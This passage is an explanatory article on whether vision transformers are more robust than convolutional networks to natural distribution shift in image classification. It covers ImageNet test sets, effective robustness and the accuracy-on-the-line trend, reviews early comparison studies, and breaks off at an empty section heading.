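# Are vision transformers more robust than convolutional networks to natural distribution shift?

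## What are the two kinds of network, and what is natural distribution shift?

Convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs) are the two main designs for image recognition software. A CNN slides small learned filters over the image. A ViT cuts the image into patches and relates them to one another using self-attention. Both reach high accuracy on test images that resemble their training images, and both lose accuracy on images that differ, such as drawings or photos taken from odd angles. The question is whether ViTs lose less, and if so, whether their architecture is the reason.

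The answer matters in practice because a developer can swap one network for another without collecting new photographs or labels. If the design alone made a model robust, the swap would be an inexpensive way to get a reliable model. The known alternative, training on larger and more varied data, costs more. Shortly before vision transformers appeared, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran 204 image classifiers under 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* and found that nothing else helped against several natural shifts. A year later, Paul and Chen (2021) asked in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* whether transformers might be "inherently more robust" and answered yes. Studies that matched the compared models more closely have since found a smaller advantage, no advantage, or an advantage for convolutional networks.

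Nearly all the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes. In-distribution accuracy usually means accuracy on the validation photographs.

### Convolutional networks

An image enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, typically covering 3×3 positions. At each place on the grid the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the values beneath them and adds up the products:

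output(i, j) = Σ w(a, b, c) · x(i + a, j + b, c)

Here a and b index the nine positions of the filter, and c indexes the color channels (in later layers, the outputs of earlier filters). The filter uses the same weights at every position in the image, so one that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it in any other. If the object moves, the response moves with it, a property called translation equivariance. Each output depends only on a small neighborhood, so distant parts of the image combine only when layers are stacked. For example, two 3×3 layers in a row cover 5×5 pixels.

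Very deep stacks were hard to train. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%), and did worse even on the training images. Their remedy was the residual block, which adds the block's input x to whatever its layers F compute:

y = F(x) + x

The layers then have to learn only a correction to the input, and where no correction helps, training can push their weights toward zero. These shortcuts lowered the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. Networks that use them are called ResNets. The 50-layer version, ResNet-50, has about 25.6 million parameters and is used throughout the robustness literature as the standard CNN.

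### Vision transformers

The transformer came from machine translation. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible. Their ViT-Base model processes a 224×224-pixel photograph as follows.

1. It cuts the image into 14×14 = 196 patches of 16×16 pixels. With three colors, each patch is a list of 768 numbers.
2. One learned linear map turns each list into a vector, the patch embedding. The model adds a learned position vector to each embedding, because self-attention by itself ignores the order of its inputs.
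3. An extra learned vector, the class token, joins the 196 patch vectors.
4. The 197 vectors pass through 12 blocks. Each block has a self-attention layer, which mixes information between vectors, and a small two-layer network, which processes each vector separately. Both add their input to their output, as a residual block does.
5. A classifier takes the class token as it stands after the last block and computes a score for each class.

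Self-attention is the step with no counterpart in a ResNet. Put the vectors into a matrix X, one per row. Three learned matrices produce queries Q = XW_Q, keys K = XW_K and values V = XW_V, and the layer computes

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Each entry of QKᵀ is the inner product of one patch's query with another patch's key, which is large when the two match. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query (64 in ViT-Base), keeps these numbers from getting too large. The softmax turns each row into positive weights that sum to one, and multiplying by V gives every patch a weighted average of the values of all patches. ViT-Base does this twelve times in parallel in each layer, with separate learned matrices, and merges the results. Unlike a convolution's weights, which are fixed after training, the attention weights depend on the input image.

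### Where the designs differ

The most obvious difference is how far across an image a single layer can combine information. A 3×3 filter mixes only neighboring positions, while self-attention can connect opposite corners in the first layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far the attention weights extended. In the lowest layers, some of the parallel units, or heads, already covered most of the image, while others stayed local.

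A convolution also builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it occurs. A ViT has almost no such assumptions and must learn spatial relations from data, which puts it at a disadvantage on small datasets. When trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularization, the first ViTs were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size. They overtook ResNets only after pretraining on much larger datasets of 14 to 300 million images. Differences in training data can therefore easily be mistaken for differences between the two designs.

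ResNets and ViTs also differ in three ways that seem minor. The first layer of a ResNet uses overlapping 7×7 filters, while a ViT has a patchify stem, which cuts the image into patches that do not overlap. Both networks use normalization, which rescales intermediate values to keep training stable, but a ResNet uses statistics from the whole batch of training images (batch normalization), while a ViT normalizes each vector separately (layer normalization). For the activation function, the nonlinear step between layers, a ResNet uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and a ViT uses GELU, a smoother variant.

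Four other model families recur, and they blur the line between the two camps.

- **BiT.** Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019), in *Big Transfer (BiT)*, pretrained enlarged ResNets on large labeled datasets and then fine-tuned them, that is, trained them further on the target task.
- **DeiT.** Touvron, Cord and colleagues (2020), in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention*, kept the ViT architecture but changed the training, and reached 81.8% with ImageNet as the only data. An optional version also learns from the predictions of a convolutional "teacher".
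- **Swin.** Liu, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Swin Transformer*, confined self-attention to windows of 7×7 patches and shifted the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders. Swin merges patches as it goes deeper, so its internal maps shrink in stages like those of a CNN.
- **ConvNeXt.** Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, rebuilt a ResNet along the lines of Swin without adding any attention.

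| Family | How it mixes positions | First layer | Normalization | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 3×3 filters | 7×7 filters, overlapping | batch | ReLU |
| BiT | 3×3 filters | as ResNet | group | ReLU |
| ConvNeXt | 7×7 filters, one per channel | 4×4 patches | layer | GELU, one per block |
| ViT, DeiT | self-attention over the whole image | patches, usually 16×16 | layer | GELU, one per block |
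| Swin | self-attention in 7×7 windows | 4×4 patches | layer | GELU, one per block |

The ConvNeXt experiment changed one design choice at a time. In the ResNet-50 size class, the patchify stem raised ImageNet accuracy from 79.4% to 79.5%, larger filters raised it from 79.9% to 80.6%, and removing most of the activations added 0.7 points. Switching from ReLU to GELU made no difference. The finished network reached 82.0%, against 81.3% for the Swin model of the same size. These figures measure in-distribution accuracy, so they don't settle which kind of network is more robust, but they show that a comparison between a transformer and a CNN involves several design choices, most of which have nothing to do with attention.

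### Natural shift, synthetic shift and adversarial perturbation

Distribution shift means that test images come from a different source than training images, or follow a different pattern. Taori and colleagues classify shifts mainly by how the difference arises. A shift is natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, so the difference comes from what people photographed or drew and how they collected the images. It is synthetic if someone altered existing images with software to test robustness.

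Adversarial perturbations are a special case. They too are made by software, and Taori and colleagues count them as synthetic, but they measure something else. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, put the contrast formally. For a classifier f, an image x with label y, and a corruption c from a set C such as blur or fog, corruption robustness is an average:

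E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all changes δ smaller than some budget b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

An attacker computes δ for one classifier, and it may have little effect on another. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) changed pixels by at most one gray level to fool a ViT, and the same altered images lowered a ResNet's accuracy by only 2.5 points. Images altered to fool the ResNet lowered the ViT's accuracy by 0.4 points. Results on such attacks are weak evidence of how well a classifier handles unusual photographs.

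The labels used in the literature can be misleading. Bhojanapalli and colleagues discuss ImageNet-C under the heading "natural corruptions", although algorithms generate all of its corruptions. "Natural adversarial examples" are unaltered photographs, despite the word "adversarial".

### The test sets

**ImageNetV2** (natural) is the mildest of the shifts. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 new photographs, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They used the same photo site, a similar upload period and the same labeling instructions. Accuracy still fell by roughly 11 to 14 points; a 152-layer ResNet went from 78.3% to 67.0%. They attribute the drop to slightly harder images. Engstrom and others later corrected for bias in how the new images were selected and estimated a drop of less than 3.6 points.

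**ObjectNet** (natural) consists of crowdsourced photographs. According to *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021), its makers controlled the background, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. It shares 113 classes with ImageNet, and comparisons use only those.

**ImageNet-R** (natural) holds 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, embroideries, tattoos and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) gathered them mainly from Flickr for *The Many Faces of Robustness*. The shift is large because ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept only photographs. A ResNet-50 scores 92.1% on ordinary photographs of these classes and 36.1% on the renditions. The shift may be smaller for models trained on other data. For example, some researchers pretrain on Instagram images, which include many renditions.

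**ImageNet-Sketch** (natural) contains only drawings of the ImageNet classes, mostly in black and white. In the results published with ConvNeXt, ResNet-50 reaches 24.1% accuracy on it, compared with 76.1% on the ImageNet validation set.

**ImageNet-A** (natural, but filtered) contains 7,500 real photographs in 200 classes. For *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues downloaded labeled images and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They discarded an image if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then filtered the remaining images for variety and checked them by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly pictures, 8,925 remained after the network filter and 80 entered the final set. They estimate that people recognize about 90% of the images. ResNet-50 scores close to zero because the images were selected to fool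 it, which complicates any comparison between ResNets and other designs.

**ImageNet-C** (synthetic) applies 15 software corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, each at five levels of severity. They fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather such as snow and fog, and digital effects such as JPEG compression. The usual score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For each corruption c, one adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an early CNN:

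CE(c) = Σₛ E(s, c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, in percent, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and ResNet-50 scores 76.7. A model can lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate on all images. This is one reason researchers turned to effective robustness, which is a model's accuracy on shifted images beyond what its in-distribution accuracy predicts.

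**Stylized-ImageNet** (synthetic) comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). Style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the manner of another picture, replaces the texture of each ImageNet image and leaves the objects' outlines largely in place. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues used the dataset to train networks to rely on shape, and others use stylized images to test them.

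Much of the debate about transformers relies on these last two sets. Paul and Chen, for example, used six test sets, including ImageNet-C and a companion set of milder software perturbations, but neither ImageNetV2 nor ObjectNet. Researchers disagree about how far such results carry over to natural shift. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Hendrycks and colleagues objected. On a set of 1,000 naturally blurry photographs, they found that results tracked those for artificial blur, and they showed that training on software-altered images improved accuracy on ImageNet-R. Yet when they tested classifiers of North American storefronts on pictures from France, error rates roughly doubled whichever alteration they had used in training. A lead on ImageNet-C is therefore some evidence of robustness to blur or noise in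 real photographs, but much weaker evidence of robustness to unfamiliar places and viewpoints.

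## How can robustness be told apart from accuracy?

On any shifted test set, including ImageNet-C, one network can score higher than another simply because it is a better classifier overall. Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical models. The first model's accuracy falls from 80% on ordinary test images to 75% on shifted ones, and the second's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is still more accurate on the shifted images, but it lost 14 points while the first lost 5.

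Ignoring ordinary accuracy can produce false findings. Gu and colleagues reported that classifiers that cope well with changes between video frames also cope well with altered brightness, hue and saturation, with correlations near 0.95. When Taori and colleagues corrected for ordinary accuracy and used more carefully cleaned videos, the correlations were between 0.1 and 0.5. They also tested a network trained on images with altered saturation. It lost 1 point of accuracy when the test images' saturation changed, compared with 12 for a baseline network, but on video it lost 18 points, compared with the baseline's 19.

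### The linear trend

Correcting for accuracy requires knowing how well an ordinary model of a given accuracy would score on the shifted images. Taori and colleagues estimated this from the 78 of their 204 models that were trained on the standard ImageNet training set without special measures for robustness. For each shift, they plotted the models' shifted accuracy against their in-distribution accuracy. On suitably rescaled axes, the points fell close to a straight line. In-distribution accuracy accounted for practically all the variation in shifted accuracy on ImageNetV2 (r² = 1.00) and for 95% of it on both ObjectNet and a set of video frames. The figure was only 83% on a second set of frames, from YouTube, probably because its categories are a poor match for ImageNet's.

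In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern beyond ImageNet. They trained more than 3,000 models and ran about 100,000 evaluations, counting checkpoints saved during training. They trained many of the models on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, and others to classify satellite images (FMoW) or animals in camera-trap photos (iWildCam).

| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
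|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, a new sample gathered by the same procedure | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, same classes from another image source | 949 | 0.991 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW | later years, worst-scoring world region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained on ImageNet | new camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
| iWildCam, from scratch | new camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

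On CIFAR-10, models moved along the line but not off it when the network size, regularization or optimizer settings changed, when training stopped early, or when as little as 2% of the training images were used. Even methods that predate deep learning, such as random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers, fell on the same line as neural networks.

Why would such different models share a line? Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical setting in which linear classifiers have to. Take two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and let each image be a point in d dimensions, normally distributed around yμ with standard deviation σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ predicts the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is

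acc = Φ( θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift multiply the class mean by a, multiply the spread by g, and push the mean in a random direction. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it. The push therefore barely affects accuracy, and

Φ⁻¹(acc_shifted) ≈ (a/g) · Φ⁻¹(acc)

with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. The slope a/g depends on the shift and not on the classifier, so it doesn't matter how anyone trained the classifier. A model can leave the line if its weights carry information about the direction of the shift, and pretraining on other data is one way to get such information. An architecture would have to do something similar, for example by favoring features that the shift happens to spare. Real photographs are far more complicated than this, and Miller and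 colleagues present the result only as a starting point for a theory.

Both studies conclude that the trend holds across architectures, but neither properly tested whether it holds for transformers. All 204 models in the first study are convolutional. *Accuracy on the Line* mentions "visual transformers", but the only ViT in its model lists is one of two CLIP models, which were trained on 400 million captioned web images. On the ImageNet shifts, both this ViT and its ResNet-50 counterpart lie above the line. Neither study includes a ViT trained on ImageNet alone. The two studies established that different convolutional designs are about equally robust at the same accuracy, but they leave open whether transformers follow the same line.

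### Effective and relative robustness

Effective robustness is a model's vertical distance from the line. Taori and colleagues fit the line on logit-transformed accuracies. The logit of an accuracy p is the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers:

logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The transformation is there because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which makes each further point harder to gain near the top. Going from 90% to 95% halves the errors and counts as 0.75 on the logit scale, while going from 50% to 55% counts as only 0.20. With slope m and intercept k from the fit, the expected shifted accuracy for a model with in-distribution accuracy x is

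β(x) = logit⁻¹( m · logit(x) + k )

and the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc_shifted(f) − β( acc_in(f) )

The following example uses invented numbers, and only two baseline models where a real fit would use dozens.

1. The baseline models score 70% and 80% in-distribution, and 58% and 70% under shift.
2. The logits of the in-distribution scores are 0.847 and 1.386, and those of the shifted scores are 0.323 and 0.847. The line through the two points has slope m = 0.973 and intercept k = −0.502.
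3. Model A scores 76% in-distribution, a logit of 1.153. The line gives 0.620, which converts back to an expected 65.0% under shift.
4. Model B scores 82% in-distribution. The same steps give an expected 72.6%.
5. Under shift, A actually scores 66% and B scores 72.6%. A has one point of effective robustness and B has none.

B is 6.6 points more accurate than A on the shifted images, and its accuracy drops slightly less, by 9.4 points against 10. Neither fact makes B more robust in this sense, because an ordinary model with B's accuracy on the original images would have done just as well on the shifted ones. The raw drop is also a poor measure of robustness, since it tends to shrink as models improve.

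Measured effective robustness on ImageNetV2 is small. EfficientNet-L2, a convolutional network trained partly on 300 million extra images, was among the best models, with 88.3% in-distribution accuracy. The line implied that a model this accurate would drop 8.6 points. EfficientNet-L2 dropped 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

A model can also have high effective robustness and be useless. Miller and colleagues point out that one can build such a model by making it sometimes ignore the image and guess. If the hypothetical baseline model that scores 80% and 70% guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half the images, its scores fall to about 40% and 35%. The line predicts a second score of 29% for a model whose first score is 40%, so this model has about six points of effective robustness.

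Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, relative robustness. If f′ is a modified version of a model f, then

τ(f′) = acc_shifted(f′) − acc_shifted(f)

The guessing model's relative robustness, τ, is −35 points. A modification is useful only if both effective and relative robustness are positive, and in practice the two can differ widely. Taori and colleagues tested models trained to resist adversarial perturbations on short runs of video frames, scoring each run by the worst prediction. On one of the two video sets, these models averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness. However, the ResNet-50 versions averaged −8.5 points of relative robustness, so the unmodified network was still the better choice.

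One can treat replacing a convolutional network with a ViT as a modification and subtract the original network's accuracy under shift from the ViT's. This difference is what matters to a developer choosing between two finished models. Effective robustness instead measures whether the ViT gained anything under shift that a more accurate convolutional network would not also have gained.

### What would count as an effect of architecture

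Suppose researchers train many convolutional networks and many ViTs on the same data, then plot each model's accuracy on shifted images against its in-distribution accuracy. If the ViTs lie consistently above the line for convolutional networks, at in-distribution accuracies that both families reach and on several kinds of shift, then in-distribution accuracy doesn't explain their lead, and architecture might. If the ViTs lie on the line, any lead on shifted images is explained by higher in-distribution accuracy. Taori and colleagues allowed for the first outcome, noting that on shifts they hadn't tested, expected accuracy might depend on architecture as well as on in-distribution accuracy.

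Comparing one ViT with one ResNet cannot show which architecture is more robust, because individual models scatter around the line. In the ImageNetV2 results, several ResNet-50s trained without robustness measures range from −0.77 to +0.31 points of effective robustness. The standard models as a whole range more widely, from −0.87 for a wide 101-layer ResNet to +1.01 for GoogLeNet, an early convolutional network. The test set is also small enough for chance to matter. With 10,000 images and an accuracy near 70%, the 95% margin of error is about 0.9 points either way. Training differences and chance could therefore easily produce a one-point lead for one ViT over one ResNet.

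A comparison that reports only raw ImageNet-A scores can make a small lead in accuracy look like a large lead in robustness. The dataset's images were filtered using ResNet-50, so a plot of ImageNet-A accuracy against ImageNet accuracy bends sharply at ResNet-50's accuracy. Less accurate models score close to chance (0.5%). Above the bend, each additional point of ImageNet accuracy brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so two equally robust convolutional networks that differ by two points on ImageNet can differ by 16 or more on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines on either side of the bend.

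### Limits of the measure

Effective robustness is measured relative to a set of baseline models. If the baseline contains only convolutional networks, and ViTs of equal accuracy do two points better under shift, the ViTs get an effective robustness of +2. If half the baseline models are ViTs, the line fitted to the baseline moves up, so the same ViTs get about +1 and the convolutional networks about −1. The gap between the families is two points in both cases, but the number for either family alone is hard to interpret without knowing which models the baseline includes.

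Differences in training data make the comparison harder. A baseline fitted to models trained only on ImageNet is a fair standard for other such models, but less so for models pretrained on other images, which may resemble those in the shifted test. On ImageNet-R, some convolutional networks trained on extra data reached up to 29.1 points of effective robustness, but it is unclear how much of this came from renditions in that data. Extra data doesn't always help, though. All five BiT networks in the collection, pretrained on the larger version of ImageNet, fell 0.3 to 1.4 points below the ImageNetV2 line.

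Miller and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet on CIFAR-10 images, without any training on CIFAR-10. These networks followed a different line from the ordinary one, closer to equal accuracy on the original and shifted tests. Pretrained networks that were trained further on CIFAR-10 followed the ordinary line. The networks all had ordinary convolutional designs, so the difference came from what they had trained on.

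The training recipe can have a similar effect. On the camera-trap photos, the strength of a common form of regularization, weight decay, seemed to change the trend for pretrained networks. On ImageNet-R, training on heavily altered images gave a ResNet-50 about 10 points of effective robustness. A ViT above the convolutional line is therefore evidence about architecture only if both families were trained on the same data with the same recipe.

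On some shifts, no usable line relates in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues trained models to detect tumors in tissue images from several hospitals and tested them on images from another hospital. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance on this task, to 95%. Averaging ten training runs per model did not remove the spread. The trend was also weak on CIFAR-10 images with artificial noise (R² = 0.44). When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, R² rose to 0.93, as they expected from their mathematical model. They also found more regular trends on ImageNet-C than on the CIFAR-10 equivalent, so correcting for accuracy on ImageNet-C is somewhat safer than the CIFAR-10 result suggests.

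The trend reverses under some conditions. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 convolutional networks on satellite images, arranging the data so that the region of the world was a misleading clue to the label and adding label noise at a rate of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every noisy training label, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower accuracy under shift. The trend was positive, as usual, when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when networks did not fit all the noise.

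Sanyal and colleagues attribute the reversal to memorized false labels. The features that determine the true label can't account for a false one, so a network that memorizes false labels has to use irrelevant features. Those features do little harm on familiar images, but they change under shift and then cause errors. More data can make this worse, since at a fixed noise rate a larger dataset contains more false labels. In their simulations with noisy labels, larger datasets raised in-distribution accuracy and lowered accuracy under shift. The experiment with satellite images combined a very high noise rate with a planted misleading clue, so it shows that the trend can reverse but does not show that it does so on ImageNet.

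Two more recent papers question what the trend means even where it holds. Both concern spurious correlations, which are clues that work in the training data but not elsewhere. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, a model trained mostly on images of cows on pasture and camels on sand may label any animal on grass a cow. Relying on such clues should raise a model's accuracy on familiar images and lower it on shifted ones. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that popular benchmarks rarely show this because their shifted images leave the clues largely intact. If so, a tight line is partly the result of undemanding test images.

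Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, attribute the trend partly to averaging over dissimilar images. Their method searches a shifted test set for groups of related images on which the trend does not hold, and it found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Averaging could also hide differences between architectures. A ViT and a convolutional network might fall on the same line for ObjectNet as a whole but differ on, say, objects seen from above, if an opposite difference on other images cancels it out.

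## Why did early studies conclude that transformers were more robust?

Between March and June 2021, four research groups published the first comparisons of ViTs and convolutional networks under shift. They compared raw accuracy on altered or unusual images, sometimes along with the drop from accuracy on ordinary images, but fitted no trend lines. Three of the groups concluded that transformers were more robust. The fourth, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, concluded that transformers were at least as robust once they had enough pretraining data. In *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) called the literature's conclusion "almost unanimous" and noted that researchers often credited self-attention.

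### The effect of pretraining data

Bhojanapalli and colleagues obtained trained networks from the developers of ViT and BiT. Each family came in three versions, one trained only on ImageNet, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k (about 12.8 million images), and one pretrained on JFT-300M, a Google collection of 300 million images. The developers had fine-tuned all of them on ImageNet. ViT-L/16 is the large ViT with 16×16-pixel patches, and ResNet-101x3 has 101 layers, each three times the usual width.

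The ViT and the ResNet are roughly similar in size, with 307 million and 401 million parameters. When trained only on ImageNet, the ViT scored 17.9% on ImageNet-R and the ResNet scored 24.5%. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k put the ViT ahead, 40.6% to 35.9%, and with JFT-300M it led by 65.3% to 62.6%. But the ranking also reversed on ordinary validation images, where the ViT trailed by 3.8 points without extra data and led by less than a point with it. Across all their results, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that the network with the higher ImageNet accuracy usually did better on the shifted images too.

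The comparison changes if one pairs the networks by ImageNet accuracy instead of size, as in this selection from their results (accuracy in percent):

| Pretraining data | Network | ImageNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ViT-B/16 | 77.9 | 21.9 | 7.0 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet only | ResNet-101x1 | 78.0 | 23.0 | 6.3 | 50.2 |
| ImageNet-21k | ViT-B/16 | 84.0 | 38.0 | 26.7 | 65.8 |
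| ImageNet-21k | ResNet-50x3 | 84.1 | 34.0 | 20.4 | 59.9 |
| JFT-300M | ViT-L/16 | 87.1 | 65.3 | 44.0 | 76.1 |
| JFT-300M | ResNet-152x4 | 87.3 | 68.5 | 51.2 | 73.4 |

In every pair, the ViT did 2 to 6 points better on the software-generated corruptions of ImageNet-C. Neither family led consistently on the two natural shifts, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. After pretraining on JFT-300M, the ResNet was 3 points ahead on ImageNet-R and 7 points ahead on ImageNet-A, even though ImageNet-A is biased against ResNets. The ViT matched the ResNet's accuracy with 307 million parameters to the ResNet's 965 million, but at equal accuracy it was not more robust on these two test sets.

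Among networks pretrained on JFT-300M, error rates fell faster with model size for ViTs than for ResNets, and Bhojanapalli and colleagues expected the gap in robustness to widen with still larger models. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, however, larger ViTs gained no more than larger ResNets, except on ImageNet-C.

### A transformer against an enlarged ResNet

Paul and Chen drew a stronger conclusion from a narrower set of networks. They compared published ViT and BiT models, all pretrained on ImageNet-21k. Their main pair seems well matched in size and accuracy. ViT-L/16 has 305 million parameters and a published ImageNet accuracy of 85.15%, and BiT R101x3, the same design as ResNet-101x3 above, has 388 million and 84.7%. But Paul and Chen acknowledged that the two families were trained with different optimizers and that only ViT used dropout, a form of regularization that switches off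 random units during training.

On ImageNet-C, the ViT had an mCE of 45.45 and BiT 58.27 (lower is better). The ViT even beat the 53.6 of a network trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, two augmentation methods intended to protect against such corruptions. But its lead over BiT varied widely by corruption. At the highest severity, the ViT classified 36% of images with glass blur correctly and BiT 16%, but under Gaussian noise the scores were 39% and 36%. The smaller ViT-B/16 did worse under Gaussian noise than the smallest BiT, with 23% correct against 26%. A convolutional network trained with Noisy Student, a method that combines extra images with strong augmentation, had the best mCE in the comparison, 28.3.

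ImageNet-P, the companion set of milder perturbations, measures how often a prediction changes as software gradually alters an image. The ViT's predictions changed 33% as often as AlexNet's, and BiT's changed 50% as often. The ViT also scored higher than BiT on ImageNet-R and was better at recognizing images from unfamiliar classes as anomalies.

The most striking result came from ImageNet-A, where Paul and Chen reported 28.10% accuracy for ViT-L/16, "4.3x higher" than BiT R101x3. But their appendix lists BiT R101x3 at 10.43%, which makes the ViT's score 2.7 times as high. The 4.3x ratio roughly fits BiT R101x1, which scored 6.41% and has about a seventh of the ViT's parameters. Bhojanapalli and colleagues got almost the same score for ViT-L/16, 28.1%, but 25.0% for a ResNet-101x3 pretrained on the same data, so the ViT led by about 3 points instead of nearly 18. Image preparation may explain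 much of this discrepancy. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* used the resizing and cropping recommended for each model and reported 53.1% for BiT R101x3 and 46.4% for a ViT-L/16.

Even Paul and Chen's own results on one test, ImageNet-9, counted against the ViT. ImageNet-9 sorts images into nine broad classes, and software pastes each object onto a background from either another image of the same class or an image of a random class. A classifier that relies on backgrounds should do much worse with the random-class backgrounds.

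| Network | Same-class background | Random background | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiT R101x3 | 81.19% | 76.62% | 4.57 |
| ViT-L/16 | 88.49% | 81.68% | 6.81 |
| ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 78.9% | 7.3 |

The ViT was more accurate on both kinds of image, but BiT's accuracy differed less between them, so BiT seems to have relied less on the background. Paul and Chen nevertheless counted ImageNet-9 as further evidence that ViTs are more robust. In a related test with the same images, the models had to detect objects that a change of background could make unrecognizable. ResNet-50 scored 22.3%, the ViT 20.0% and BiT 3.8%.

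### Hidden and corrupted images

The largest differences between transformers and convolutional networks came from images with missing parts. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) tested three transformer families, ViT, DeiT and T2T, and used ResNet-50 as their main convolutional comparison. They divided each ImageNet validation image into 196 patches, blacked out a random selection and measured how accurately each network classified what remained. With half the patches gone, ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, while DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, scored 70%. With 90% gone, the larger DeiT-B still scored 37%.

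Black squares that line up with a transformer's patches might give it an unfair advantage, since they leave its other patches untouched. Naseer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the squares shifted off the grid, with squares of other sizes, and with single black pixels. The transformers generally kept their lead, but it shrank considerably when the squares were very large, and ViT-L lost much of its accuracy when the squares were off the grid. RegNetY, a stronger convolutional family, did somewhat better than ResNet-50 but still worse than the smallest DeiT. When the researchers shrank each picture and placed it in a corner of a black frame, DeiT-S scored 62.9% on average and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%.

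Paul and Chen found a much smaller difference when they masked squares in 1,000 images. With half of each image covered, ViT-L/16 scored 60.4% and BiT R101x3 scored 52%. The ViT was already 4 points ahead on the uncovered images, so masking accounts for only about half of its 8-point lead. The far larger gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 may be partly due to training, because DeiT's training recipe includes erasing random rectangles from images. An object behind a fence or another object looks quite different from a photograph with black squares, so these results are weak evidence about robustness to natural shift.

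For corruptions, Naseer and colleagues reported an mCE of 54.6 for DeiT-S and 76.7 for ResNet-50, which fell to 65.3 when the ResNet was trained with AugMix. They observed that every network trained with augmentation, transformer or convolutional, had a lower mCE than every network trained without it. The transformer's advantage disappeared with one change of training. When they trained DeiT-S on Stylized-ImageNet without augmentation, its mCE rose to 84.0, worse than the 77.3 of a ResNet-50 trained on stylized images. However, that DeiT-S classified only 52.5% of ordinary ImageNet images correctly, so its high mCE partly reflects a poor classifier.

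Naseer and colleagues also used most of their fifteen datasets to test how well the networks cope with new kinds of images. They kept each trained network fixed and fitted a simple linear classifier to its outputs for a new task, such as recognizing traffic signs, fungi or bird species. DeiT-T did better than ResNet-50 on all of these tasks, with about a fifth as many parameters. Transformers also did better on average when the new classifier had only a few labeled images to learn from, including hand-drawn sketches. Because the new classifier learns from the new images, these experiments measure transfer, not how an unchanged ImageNet classifier would do on unfamiliar photographs. The study included neither ImageNetV2 nor ImageNet-R.

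### Comparing kinds of shift

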